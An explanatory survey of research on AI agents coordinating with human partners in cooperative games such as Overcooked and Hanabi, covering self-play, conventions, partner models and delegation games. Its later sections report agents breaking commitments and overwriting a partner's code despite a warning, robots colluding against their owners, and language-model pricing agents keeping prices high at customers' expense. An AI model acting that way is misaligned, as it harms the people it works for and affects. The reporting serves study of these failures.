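# Aligning AI Agents with Human Partners in Cooperative Games

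## What does it mean for an AI to be aligned with a human partner?

Human-AI coordination is the study of how an artificial agent can work with a person on a task that both have reason to finish. Much of the research uses cooperative games, in which all players receive the same score. Games have exact rules and a clear measure of success, and experimenters can repeat them as often as they like. The agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a very large number of games and adjusts its behaviour towards actions that have earned points. An agent that has learned by playing with other programs may earn a nearly perfect score with them and still be a poor partner for a person. Researchers therefore treat working well with a human partner as a separate goal from skill at the game.

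In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen, and the team scores whenever either cook delivers a soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) describes how agents trained only with copies of themselves played with people. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one, whereas people use both. The agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one, and neither gained from the delay. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such agents usually allowed for only one direction of travel, and they kept colliding with people coming the other way until those people stepped aside.

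*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes strangers in a park who run to help an injured cyclist. They need to call an ambulance, check the cyclist's breathing and look for a doctor. They all want the same outcome, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them share no language. The paper calls this an ad hoc team and challenges AI researchers to build an agent that could join one. Its main focus is teams of robots and programs from different makers. The two standard test beds date from 2019. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposes the card game Hanabi and sets two tasks in it, learning a good way of playing for a whole team at once and playing with unknown teammates after only a few games. Carroll's group built the Overcooked environment and tested its agents with real people. *Unifying Partner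 and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of papers on cooperating with new partners in Overcooked at more than 700.

### The two games

The research version of Overcooked is a simplified version of a commercial video game. The kitchen is a grid, and at every timestep each cook moves one step in any of four directions, stays put, or chooses "interact" to use whatever they are facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot and wait 20 timesteps. One of them tips the soup into a dish and carries it to the serving counter, and both players receive 20 points. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 timesteps, so 200 points means ten soups. Zhang and colleagues gave each person 200 timesteps with each agent, and other studies also vary in length, so raw scores from different studies are not comparable.

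Most studies use some or all of the five original kitchens, called layouts, which make different demands on a pair:

| Layout | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around each other in a tight space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work, since one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction of travel between opposite corners |
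| Forced Coordination | Working out a joint plan, since neither cook can serve a dish alone |
| Counter Circuit | Finding a shortcut: passing onions across the counter is better than carrying them round |

In Hanabi the difficulty lies in communication. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each colour with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight tokens and identifies every card of a chosen colour or rank in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The final score is one point per card on the stacks, with a maximum of 25, though some shuffles make 25 impossible. A team that loses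 all three lives scores zero. Some earlier studies instead counted the cards played before the team lost its last life, which makes a failed partnership look much less severe.

Hint tokens are so scarce that players must also draw conclusions from a partner's choice of one hint over another. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the opening tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team must use these to identify 25 cards by both colour and rank. One hint can touch several cards, but literal information still runs short. If a partner points out a single red card early on, an experienced player will usually play it, because there was little other reason to mention it.

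Anyone who thinks about the partner's motives can make that inference, but other signals are arbitrary. One of the agents in the Hanabi study used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another, from a separate run of the same training method, used the different colours to indicate which card to play. Each signal is a *convention*, a way of acting or signalling that works only because the partners share it. Human players use conventions too. Many who play online follow the H-group conventions, a written set of rules for giving and reading hints, which lets strangers agree on a system before the game starts. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with pickup soccer, where teammates may settle beforehand who goes in goal. It argues that the standard formulation of *zero-shot coordination*, cooperation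 with a new partner without practising together, overlooks such agreements.

### A score for a partnership

Both games are *common-payoff games*, in which all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains at a partner's expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes such situations of pure common interest from mixed-motive ones, where trust, deception and broken commitments become problems. The *reward* is the number players receive at each step, such as 20 when a soup reaches the counter and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing an action based on what the player has seen so far. The rule may involve chance, and in Hanabi it has to draw on past hints and plays because no player sees all the cards.

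Call the AI's policy A and the human's policy H. The value of their partnership is the total reward that they can expect to earn together:

J(A, H) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the game at step t, aₜ and hₜ are the AI's and the human's actions, R is the shared reward, and the sum runs over all steps of the game. E is the average over all chance events, such as the shuffle of the deck. Some versions give later rewards less weight. If the two players' positions differ, as in an asymmetric kitchen, it makes sense to average over both ways of assigning the AI and the human to them.

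The same notation describes the other tests in this field. *Self-play* pairs an agent with a copy of itself, and its score is J(A, A). *Cross-play* pairs the agent with a partner B that it did not train with, and its score is J(A, B). If B comes from a separate run of the same training method that started with different random numbers, researchers call the test *inter-seed cross-play*. The *best response* to a person H is the policy A that maximizes J(A, H).

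An agent's score with a copy of itself can be very different from its score with a person, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each trip round the ring-shaped kitchen earns 20 points if both cooks go the same way and nothing if they meet head-on. An agent that always goes clockwise scores 20 per trip in self-play, the maximum, but averages 8 with a person who goes anticlockwise on six trips out of ten. An agent that always goes anticlockwise also scores 20 in self-play, but averages 12 with this person. A third agent waits to see which way its partner turns and then follows. It scores 20 with this person, but two copies of it might stand still for the whole game, each waiting for the other to move.

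H in this formula is one particular person. For a whole population, the natural measure is the average of J(A, H) over the people the agent might meet. This average still treats each person's policy as fixed, although people learn as they play.

Nobody can write H down, so experimenters must either bring in people, which is slow and expensive, or build substitutes. The usual way to build one is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy on recorded human play to predict the action a person took in each situation. A cloned policy can serve as a *human model*, which is the agent's partner during training, or as a *human proxy*, which stands in for a person in a test. The model and the proxy should come from different recordings, or the test will overstate the agent's performance. Carroll and colleagues therefore split their recorded games in two and cloned the model from one part and the proxy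 from the other.

Clones also have weaknesses. The Overcooked clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made them take a random action. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, had far more data for Hanabi, including 101,096 two-player games. They still trained their clones further with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from human play, because cloning alone works poorly in situations missing from the data. A score with a proxy measures performance only with that proxy, so the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats performance with human proxies, with independently trained agents and with actual players as separate tests.

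### Goals, behaviour and attitude

The phrase "aligned with its partner" may describe an AI's goals, its behaviour or the partner's attitude to it. An agent can do well on any two of these and badly on the third.

*Goal alignment* means that the AI pursues what its partner wants from the task. In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same points, so their goals are aligned by design as long as the person is actually playing for points. Some training methods drop that assumption. Hidden-utility self-play, for instance, represents human biases as hidden reward functions, so that the simulated partners play for something other than the official score. For example, a person might play Overcooked because she wants to learn to run the kitchen by herself. Her agent keeps out of her way, moves predictably and takes over every delivery that she finds hard. The score rises, she enjoys the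 session and she would choose the same agent again, but she has learned very little. J(A, H) is high because R rewards soups rather than her learning. Assistance games, in which only the human knows what the shared reward is, formalize this problem.

*Behavioural compatibility* means that the AI's actions, signals and roles fit those its partner uses. People can lack it even when they share a goal and trust one another completely. For example, two of the helpers in the park may both phone for an ambulance while nobody checks the cyclist's breathing. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a player may see within a minute that her agent always goes clockwise. She can predict it, trusts that it is working towards the next soup, and would happily play again. But in the rush she still turns anticlockwise out of habit, and they lose time whenever they collide.

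J(A, H) reflects this loss, but a low value may also come from a slow player whom no partner could help much. A fairer measure of misfit is the gap between J(A, H) and the score of the best response to the same person, because her slowness lowers both. The best response to a real person is unknown, but researchers can approximate the best response to a proxy by training an agent directly with the proxy that will later test it. Carroll and colleagues used such an agent as their "gold standard". Researchers can also count clashes directly. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports collisions per delivery in Overcooked games with 40 people as an objective measure of coordination failure.

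*Acceptability* is the person's attitude toward the AI: whether she trusts it, can predict it and wants to play with it again. Researchers measure it by asking people. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people rate Hanabi agents on statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing" and "The bot is predictable". In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed more general questionnaires. One is based on a theory of joint activity in which good partners share common ground, can anticipate each other and can redirect each other when conditions change. These scales deliberately leave out the result of the task, because a person's experience of a partner is different from the team's success.

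An agent can score well with people and still not be acceptable to them as a partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), 29 people played with two agents without being told which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning with an objective designed for unfamiliar partners. Team scores did not differ significantly between the two, yet participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. One participant scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 in three games with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest preference on the scale.

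This case does not fully separate dislike of the agent from problems with its play. Another participant complained, roughly, that Other-Play threw away the information they gave it. That complaint is as much about signals as about liking, and a team can reach a respectable score even when the agent ignores many hints. Attitude may also affect behaviour. Some participants reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and given up on cooperating with it. This probably had little effect over six games, but a person paired with such an agent every week would play differently, so H would change.

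## Why is playing well with other AIs not the same as playing well with people?

The value of a partnership depends on both players, so anyone who trains an agent to maximize it must first settle who the other player will be. A copy of the agent is free. Agents from other training runs cost computing time, and people cost money and patience. Each choice of partner gives training a different objective:

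- *Self-play:* find the policy A that maximizes J(A, A).
- *Agreement between AIs:* find the training method M that maximizes the average of J(A, A′), where A and A′ come from separate runs of M.
- *Partnership with people:* find the policy A that maximizes the average of J(A, H) over the people whom the agent may meet.

One training run doesn't determine what another will produce, so a designer who wants AIs to agree can only choose a training method whose runs tend to agree. Chirra and colleagues therefore define a learning algorithm as something that turns a game into a probability distribution over policies, and they measure cross-play by drawing each player's policy separately from such a distribution.

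### Two conventions, three tests

Suppose two players play a game in which they each choose once, simultaneously, between two conventions, X and Y. The pair earns 10 if both choose the same one and 0 otherwise. X and Y could be two readings of a Hanabi hint or two directions round a kitchen, and the rules favour neither.

A training method might settle on X or Y at random in each run, producing an agent that always plays that choice. Every agent scores 10 with its own copy, but agents from separate runs match only half the time, so they average 5 with each other. Another method settles on X every time and scores 10 in both tests. That would be enough if the only partners that mattered were AIs. But if 80% of people use Y, an agent that always plays X averages 0.2 × 10 = 2 with people, while an agent that always plays Y averages 8.

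| Training method | With its own copy | With another run | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks X or Y at random in each run | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Always picks X | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Always picks Y | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The last column shows that making agents agree with each other can make them worse partners for people. Half of the random method's runs score 2 with people and half score 8, for an average of 5. A designer who makes the runs agree on X raises the score between AIs from 5 to 10 but lowers the score with people from 5 to 2. No amount of play between AIs would reveal the mistake, because the game itself treats X and Y alike, so the designer needs some information about people.

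Imitating people uses that information but doesn't score the most points. A clone of the whole population plays Y in 80% of its games and X in the rest, so it matches a randomly chosen person with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and averages 6.8 points. Two randomly chosen people playing together also average 6.8. The best response to this population is to play Y every time, which averages 8 points.

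The same gaps appear in real training runs. Overcooked V2 is a later benchmark whose kitchens pose specific coordination problems for partners who have not trained together. In the published results that Chirra and colleagues reproduce, agents from ten self-play runs average between 145 and 195 points with copies of themselves, depending on the kitchen. When agents from different runs play together, they average 36 and 40 points in two of the six kitchens and below zero in the other four. Several methods fix self-play so that agents from separate runs can coordinate, but agents trained with one of these methods score 24.43 in Hanabi with each other and only 11.64 with bots trained on human games.

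Chirra and colleagues call a high score between separate training runs (inter-seed cross-play) necessary but not sufficient for coordination with unseen partners. It isn't strictly necessary if those partners are all people. An agent that follows its partner around the ring-shaped kitchen could do well with most people but make no progress with another follower. Inter-seed cross-play is still the field's main measure.

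### Why competition hides the problem

Self-play became known for its success in competitive games. Agents trained only with other agents played impressively against human experts in Go, Dota and StarCraft, even though people were as unfamiliar to them as they are to an agent that learned Overcooked through self-play. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these agents coped with unfamiliar human players because the games were competitive.

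In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Let V(A, B) be the amount that A can expect to win from B. The *minimax policy* is the A that maximizes its worst case, the minimum of V(A, B) over all possible opponents B. If that worst case is v, the policy wins at least v on average, whether it plays a copy of itself, a champion, or someone pressing keys at random. An opponent who departs from the best play can't reduce A's expected winnings. Self-play in such games should move an agent towards the minimax policy, and to the extent that it gets there, unfamiliar opponents can't exploit it.

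A policy that is optimal with its own copy in a common-payoff game has no comparable guarantee. The agent that always plays X earns 10 in training but nothing with a person who plays Y. A designer could still look for the policy with the best worst case, but that worst case may be little better. In the X/Y game, that policy tosses a coin and averages exactly 5 with any partner. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone, so every agent scores zero with a partner who stands still, and no policy can guarantee more than that.

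Carroll and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch that gives it 3 points if the human plays optimally. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent aims for an outcome that gives both players 8. The human again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

Even in a team game, an AI's individual skill can hide how hard it is to coordinate with people. Teams of humans and AIs had already done well in Dota and Capture the Flag when Carroll's group began its work, but the group thinks those teams may have benefited from the AI's own ability, with little real coordination. That is one reason to study coordination in a game set in a cramped kitchen, where even a highly skilled player can't move through a partner who is in the way.

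### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll's group compared agents that had never seen human play with agents built around a model of it. Of those without human data, one learned by self-play. Another learned by *population-based training*, in which several agents train with one another and the weaker ones are eliminated. Here, three agents trained in every possible pairing, then a copy of the best one with slightly altered settings replaced the worst. The group also tested a planner, which calculated a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks, took its own first action, observed what its partner did and calculated again.

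To model people, the researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded them playing with each other in the five original kitchens. They discarded incomplete games and games in which two people earned less than roughly what one could have earned alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long. The clones could not learn from the raw grid with so little data, so the researchers gave them a hand-made summary of it, which included details such as the distance to the nearest onion and to a pot that was ready. Most clones scored about as well with each other as an average human pair in three kitchens, but did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

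The main agent in the study is trained as a best response to such a clone. Because the clone never changes, the training program can treat it as part of the kitchen and use ordinary reinforcement learning for a single agent. In most kitchens, however, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start relied on the clone to cook and never learned to play well itself. The researchers therefore began with self-play, in which the agent is paired with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call this method "behavioral cloning play".

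In simulation, each agent played with the second clone, the human proxy. The researchers averaged scores over 100 games and five training runs per agent. They show these averages only as bars, without exact numbers, but the order is clear. Agents from self-play and population-based training scored very well with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match a clone that only imitated people. The best response to that clone did much better and came closer to the gold standard, an agent trained with the proxy itself. The imitating clone tended to finish in between, much as 6.8 lies between 2 and 8 in the X/Y game. Even the gold standard scored less with the proxy than self-play agents scored with themselves, so a poor fit with the partner explains only part of the drop in those agents' scores.

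Planning was feasible in only two kitchens. In those, the joint planner outscored the learned agents when it played with itself but did far worse with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed a partner who wasted no steps. A planner that had the proxy's exact policy did well. A planner that used the other clone as its model of the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. All the players in the planning tests acted without randomness, so once they blocked each other they stayed stuck. A roughly correct model of the partner was therefore enough for the learned agents but not for these planners.

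Sixty people then played with the learned agents. Each played with only one kind of agent and went through all five kitchens in the same order. The best response to the clone earned more than both other agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant effect on the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the best response outscored both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). In some kitchens it also did significantly better with people than people did with each other. This comparison slightly understates how well the human pairs played, because their games were longer and they had no reason to hurry as timestep 400 approached.

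The best response had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people worked out how to handle the more rigid agents. In Cramped Room, for instance, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to one route to the counter even when someone stood in the way. People learned to keep clear of it, but the proxy couldn't learn anything. People had to adapt less to the best response. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it kept to the shorter path when fetching soup, but when carrying onions it tended to take whichever direction suited the person.

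Several features of the study weaken its conclusion about people. The researchers removed 41 games, some because the person did nothing or the game ended early, and many because the person was plainly testing the agent, for example by getting in its way, instead of trying to cook. But a person who tests an agent is still a human partner. When the researchers included the uncooperative games, the advantage over population-based training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The agents that people played with also had somewhat different training settings from those in the published simulations, because the researchers improved the settings after the human games. Finally, each agent trained in only one kitchen. An agent trained in many kitchens might have learned more general habits, perhaps closer to human ones, even through self-play.

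Training with a clone may have helped for a reason other than the clone's resemblance to people. Clones behave more erratically than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider variety of situations, and that variety may explain the benefit. Carroll's group considers this unlikely because population-based training also adds variety and planners can cope with any situation, yet both failed with the proxy. But the population is weak evidence because its three agents shared one network design and learned by playing with one another, so they may well have settled on the same habits. The group concedes that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

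### How many kinds of partner can one agent suit?

Preparing an agent for a wide variety of partners does not let its designer ignore people. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Overcooked study, has argued that the larger the set of partners an agent must be robust to, the less it can coordinate with them. Suppose an agent and its partner must each choose "heads" or "tails" and try to say the same word. The agent could probably manage this with a person, but with an arbitrary partner, which might choose by any rule at all, it could do no better than chance.

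The argument can be made exact for guaranteed scores. Let S be the set of possible partners, and let g(S) be the best score that a single policy can guarantee with all of them:

g(S) = max over A of [ min over B in S of J(A, B) ]

When a partner is added to S, the minimum is taken over one more value, so g(S) can fall or stay the same but never rise. In the X/Y game, g is 10 if all partners use Y and 5 if some use X and others use Y. With n equally good conventions and at least one partner using each, g is 10/n.

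Shah argues that an agent that starts with no assumptions about people and adapts to its partner over several rounds is still learning about humans, only later, and he doubts that it would make few mistakes along the way. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a partner follows one of 100 conventions, and the agent tries them in random order because it has no reason to favor any. It will need about 50 rounds on average to find the right one. An agent that already knew which convention most people use would usually be right in the first round.

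Training with varied partners hurts an agent only when different partners call for different actions before the agent can tell them apart. An agent can see which way a person is moving within a step or two, so it can adapt to both clockwise and anticlockwise cooks with little loss. In Hanabi, it can't see what a partner means by a hint, and a wrong guess may lose the team a life. But an agent trained too narrowly, only for Y players, will play badly with the 20% of people who use X. The training partners should therefore cover the people the agent will actually meet and leave out most others. Choosing them requires knowledge of people, which the designer had hoped to do without.

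### Do agents and people call for the same abilities?

So far the case for treating people separately rests on conventions, but much of cooperation has little to do with conventions. A good partner keeps promises, answers questions and notices what others are doing, and these habits seem useful with any partner. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) theorize in *CooperBench* that cooperation between humans and AIs fundamentally relies on the same coordination abilities as cooperation between AIs. If they are right, designers could do much of the work of preparing agents for human partners by testing them with each other, which is far cheaper.

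The experiment uses 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source software libraries, each asking for two additions to the same code. Two agents receive one addition each, and neither can see the other's assignment. They work in separate copies of the code but can message each other in ordinary language at any time. An automatic procedure then merges their work and runs the tests for both additions, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. The two additions are always compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code, so agents that ignore each other are likely to make conflicting changes. For comparison, a single agent also attempts both additions.

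| Model | Tasks solved by one agent, out of 652 | Tasks solved by two agents, out of 652 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 |

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages and collided less often, but they solved no more tasks than pairs that could not communicate. Typically they agreed on who would edit which lines and never discussed what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where one agent had announced its plans and the other acted as if it had never been told. Broken commitments accounted for another 32% and poor communication for the remaining 26%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and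 the other noted the warning but went ahead and overwrote its partner's code.

These figures are for models from late 2025. In May 2026 the project's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for the newer GPT-5.5, whose agents could also exchange code directly while they worked. Pairs solved 51% of the tasks and a single agent 56%, a far smaller gap than before. When the researchers made one agent the leader, responsible for combining both agents' work, and gave the two a shared task list and notepad, pairs solved 61%, more than a single agent. In a trial on about 50 tasks, removing the notepad cut the number solved from 31 to 15. A designer can therefore supply much of what had looked like a missing social ability. Two copies of a model will accept any roles the designer assigns them, but a human colleague has her own habits and may not want to be led.

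Pairs without a leader also failed by submitting identical code in 32% of cases, because each agent had copied the other's work until only one of the two additions survived. Two followers in a ring-shaped kitchen would have a similar problem. An agent working with a human developer who stuck to her own half of the job would have avoided this mistake.

Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of human developers under the same constraints as the agents, in the version of their study presented at a conference in October 2026. The human pairs solved nine tasks out of ten, while the agents solved three out of ten. When each agent could build its own addition alone, the best models still failed about half the time as a pair. So neither the difficulty of the code nor the division of labour can explain most of the agents' failures, and the study makes a good case that coordination is a separate skill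 from programming.

An agent that plays well with other AIs may not play well with people. The study measures J(A, A′) for pairs of agents and J(H, H′) for pairs of developers, but J(A, H) can't be worked out from those two scores. If every AI used X and every person used Y, AI pairs and human pairs would each score 10, while mixed pairs would score 0.

Language models do run into such clashes, even with copies of themselves. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same small maze with different squares hidden, so that they had to pool what they knew and agree on every step. They tested 32 models, and nearly all did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) look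 the same either way, so nothing alerted them to the confusion. Davidson and colleagues are more cautious than Khatua's group about how far progress in working with people carries over to work between AIs. They call this unclear, though they expect some principles, such as the need to establish common ground, to matter in both.

An agent's failures with other agents probably carry over to people more readily than its successes. An agent that ignores its partner's warnings is likely to be a nuisance to a person too, although the person may learn to work around it, as the Overcooked players did. But two agents that succeed together may be relying on habits they happen to share that no person has. To support the same-abilities view, researchers would have to show that the agents best at cooperating with other agents are also best at cooperating with people, or that training for one kind of partnership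 improves the other. On the CooperBench tasks, that would mean pairing each agent with a human developer.

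## Is this an alignment problem or only a coordination problem?

An Overcooked agent can block its partner's path even though both are trying to make the same soup. Someone who thinks of alignment as giving machines the right goals may conclude that the agent is aligned and the pair only needs to coordinate better. Different groups of researchers work on alignment and on coordination, so where they draw the line between the two affects who studies human partners and with what methods.

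### Common interest as an edge case

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish alignment from other coordination problems by whose preferences count. In alignment research, a human *principal*, the person for whom an agent acts, has priority over the machine, and researchers try to give the machine the preferences the human intends. The group calls this a "vertical" coordination problem. Cooperative AI, the field the group proposes, is mainly about "horizontal" problems among several principals, such as drivers who want the same gap in traffic. It takes everyone's basic preferences as given, so aligning a machine with its own principal falls largely outside it. When alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have purely common interests, which the group describes as an edge case among cooperation problems.

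A person and an agent who play Overcooked for points have purely common interests, but they can still fail, just as an X player and a Y player earn nothing although both want the same 10 points. Dafoe and colleagues note that even players with purely common interests and unlimited communication need some common ground, because without it every signal is meaningless. They also cite self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at intersections. So fitting an agent to a human partner is part of Cooperative AI, but the field is mainly about trust, bargaining and commitment between players whose interests partly conflict.

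*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) distinguishes coordination from cooperation. Drivers *coordinate* when they settle on one side of the road, and they *cooperate* when they keep to it even though crossing over to overtake would get them home sooner. In a common-payoff game, players who care only about the score gain nothing by breaking a rule that works for the pair, so they only have to settle on the same rule. But *Teaming Up with AI* also counts effort as part of cooperation, and effort is a burden on the player that the score doesn't include. The Hanabi players who gave up on Other-Play had stopped cooperating in this sense, although they stood to gain from every point.

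A good score also doesn't prove that partners understand each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), populations of artificial agents coordinated very well while interpreting signals differently, but they then couldn't learn to coordinate with new partners. To rule out such misunderstandings, a population needed at least three agents that interacted with one another in every possible scenario. The experiments included no people. If the result carries over to human-AI pairs, a person and an AI could play well together for a long time despite a misunderstanding that surfaces only when one of them changes partners.

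### Humans who send agents to act for them

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models vertical and horizontal problems together. In a *delegation game*, several humans each delegate to one agent, and only the agents act. Their choices determine one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the humans. For example, two self-driving cars might choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car built to save time may take the motorway even though its passenger would prefer the view from the coast road.

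*Control* fails when an agent doesn't act in line with its own human's preferences. *Cooperation* fails when the agents don't work well together. Each has an alignment side, which concerns how similar the players' preferences are, and a capability side, which concerns how well they pursue them:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | *Individual alignment:* how closely an agent's preferences match its human's | *Individual capability:* how close an agent comes to the best response to the others |
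| Cooperation | *Collective alignment:* how closely the agents' preferences match each other | *Collective capability:* how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium towards their best joint result |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. All four measures run from 0 to 1. Individual alignment is 1 if the agent and the human rank all outcomes identically and 0 if their rankings are exactly opposite. Individual capability is where the agent's response falls between its worst possible response (0) and its best (1). Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures can vary independently, so three can be high while the fourth is low.

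Their main result limits how much the humans can lose. Let L be the gap between the best average payoff that the humans could have had and the one they get. If each agent responds as well as possible to the others, then

L ≤ k · Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(1 − CC)(w* − w₀) + F

Here IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, mᵢ is the strength of its human's preferences, and k is a constant that depends on the number of players and the measure of distance between preferences. CC is collective capability, w* is the agents' average payoff in their best outcome, w₀ is their average payoff in their worst equilibrium, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the humans' units. Individual mistakes by the agents would add another term.

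F covers fairness and is zero if the agents give each human's interests the right weight. Otherwise, even perfectly aligned and cooperative agents guarantee only that no human could do better without another doing worse. In an example from *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, 2024), two groups of hunters catch a mammoth together, but one group gets a single steak.

Agents can cooperate perfectly with each other and still fail the people they work for, as an invented example shows. Two neighbours want a heavy table moved, and each sends a robot. If the robots take opposite ends, the table moves and each neighbour gets 10. If they take the same end, it doesn't move and each neighbour gets 0. But the robots were rewarded in training for staying close together, so each robot earns 10 when they are at the same end and 0 when they are not. They signal to each other and both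 go to the left end, so each robot earns 10 and each neighbour gets 0.

Collective alignment, collective capability and both individual capabilities are all 1, because the robots have identical preferences and get the most they can. Individual alignment is 0, since each robot ranks the outcomes in exactly the reverse of its owner's order. The neighbours lose all 10 points. The table below gives each neighbour's average payoff in this case and three variations:

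| The robots' reward favours | Robots can agree on ends | Robots choose ends at random |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends, as the neighbours want | 10 | 5 |
| The same end | 0 | 5 |

Robots that share the neighbours' goal but can't agree on which end each will take still lose half the value. The formula gives the same loss, w* − w₀ = 10 − 5, because choosing at random is the robots' worst equilibrium. When the robots are misaligned, better cooperation between them lowers the neighbours' payoff from 5 to 0. Sourbut warns more generally that cooperation between two players can look like collusion to a third. In a milder version of the mammoth story, the hunters send robots that turn out to prefer fruit. The robots gather it together, for 2 points, when they could have brought back a mammoth for 10.

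Perfect control isn't enough either. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Agents that faithfully pursue their humans' conflicting interests in such a game can leave those humans with almost none of what they could have gained. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes and varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9. The humans' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. This ranking may not hold in Hanabi, where coordinating is most of the difficulty.

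The model doesn't yet describe a person who plays alongside her own agent. With one human and one agent, the agent has nobody to cooperate with, so only control remains. Sourbut and colleagues leave humans who act for themselves to future work. One could extend the model by treating the person as a player too. Suppose she and her robot both want the table moved, and both walk to the left end out of habit. Their preferences are perfectly aligned, but both have an individual capability of 0, because either could have earned 10 by going to the other end. The definition counts a clash of habits as incompetence on both sides, even if each is excellent with a familiar partner. The AI's capability is still informative, because it measures the AI's score on a scale from 0, the worst result any policy could get with this person, to 1, the result of the best response to her.

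### Three kinds of alignment among many agents

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's alignment shifts as it interacts with other agents. The paper distinguishes alignment with the objectives of other agents in a joint task (*objective alignment*), with basic ethical principles (*human value alignment*), and with what particular users want (*preferential alignment*). In its example, AI agents acting for an aid organization, two governments and a logistics company take part in a relief effort after an earthquake. All the agents share the objective of delivering medical aid, though some also pursue profit or publicity. Human values require them to protect life and distribute the aid without bias. The users' preferences conflict, because the aid organization wants to distribute aid according to need, each government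 wants its own citizens to be helped first, and the company wants to keep costs down.

The paper's central claim is that progress on one kind of alignment can damage another. Agents that learn to agree with each other may all adopt the values of the dominant one, or collude against the people they affect. Carichon and colleagues therefore call an agent aligned only if its objectives fit those of other agents without compromising the variety of users' preferences and values, or humanity's well-being. Most of their support comes from studies of human groups, including work on groupthink and deference to confident leaders, and AI agents may not behave the same way. Their clearest AI example is an experiment in which language models that set prices kept them above competitive levels, at customers' expense.

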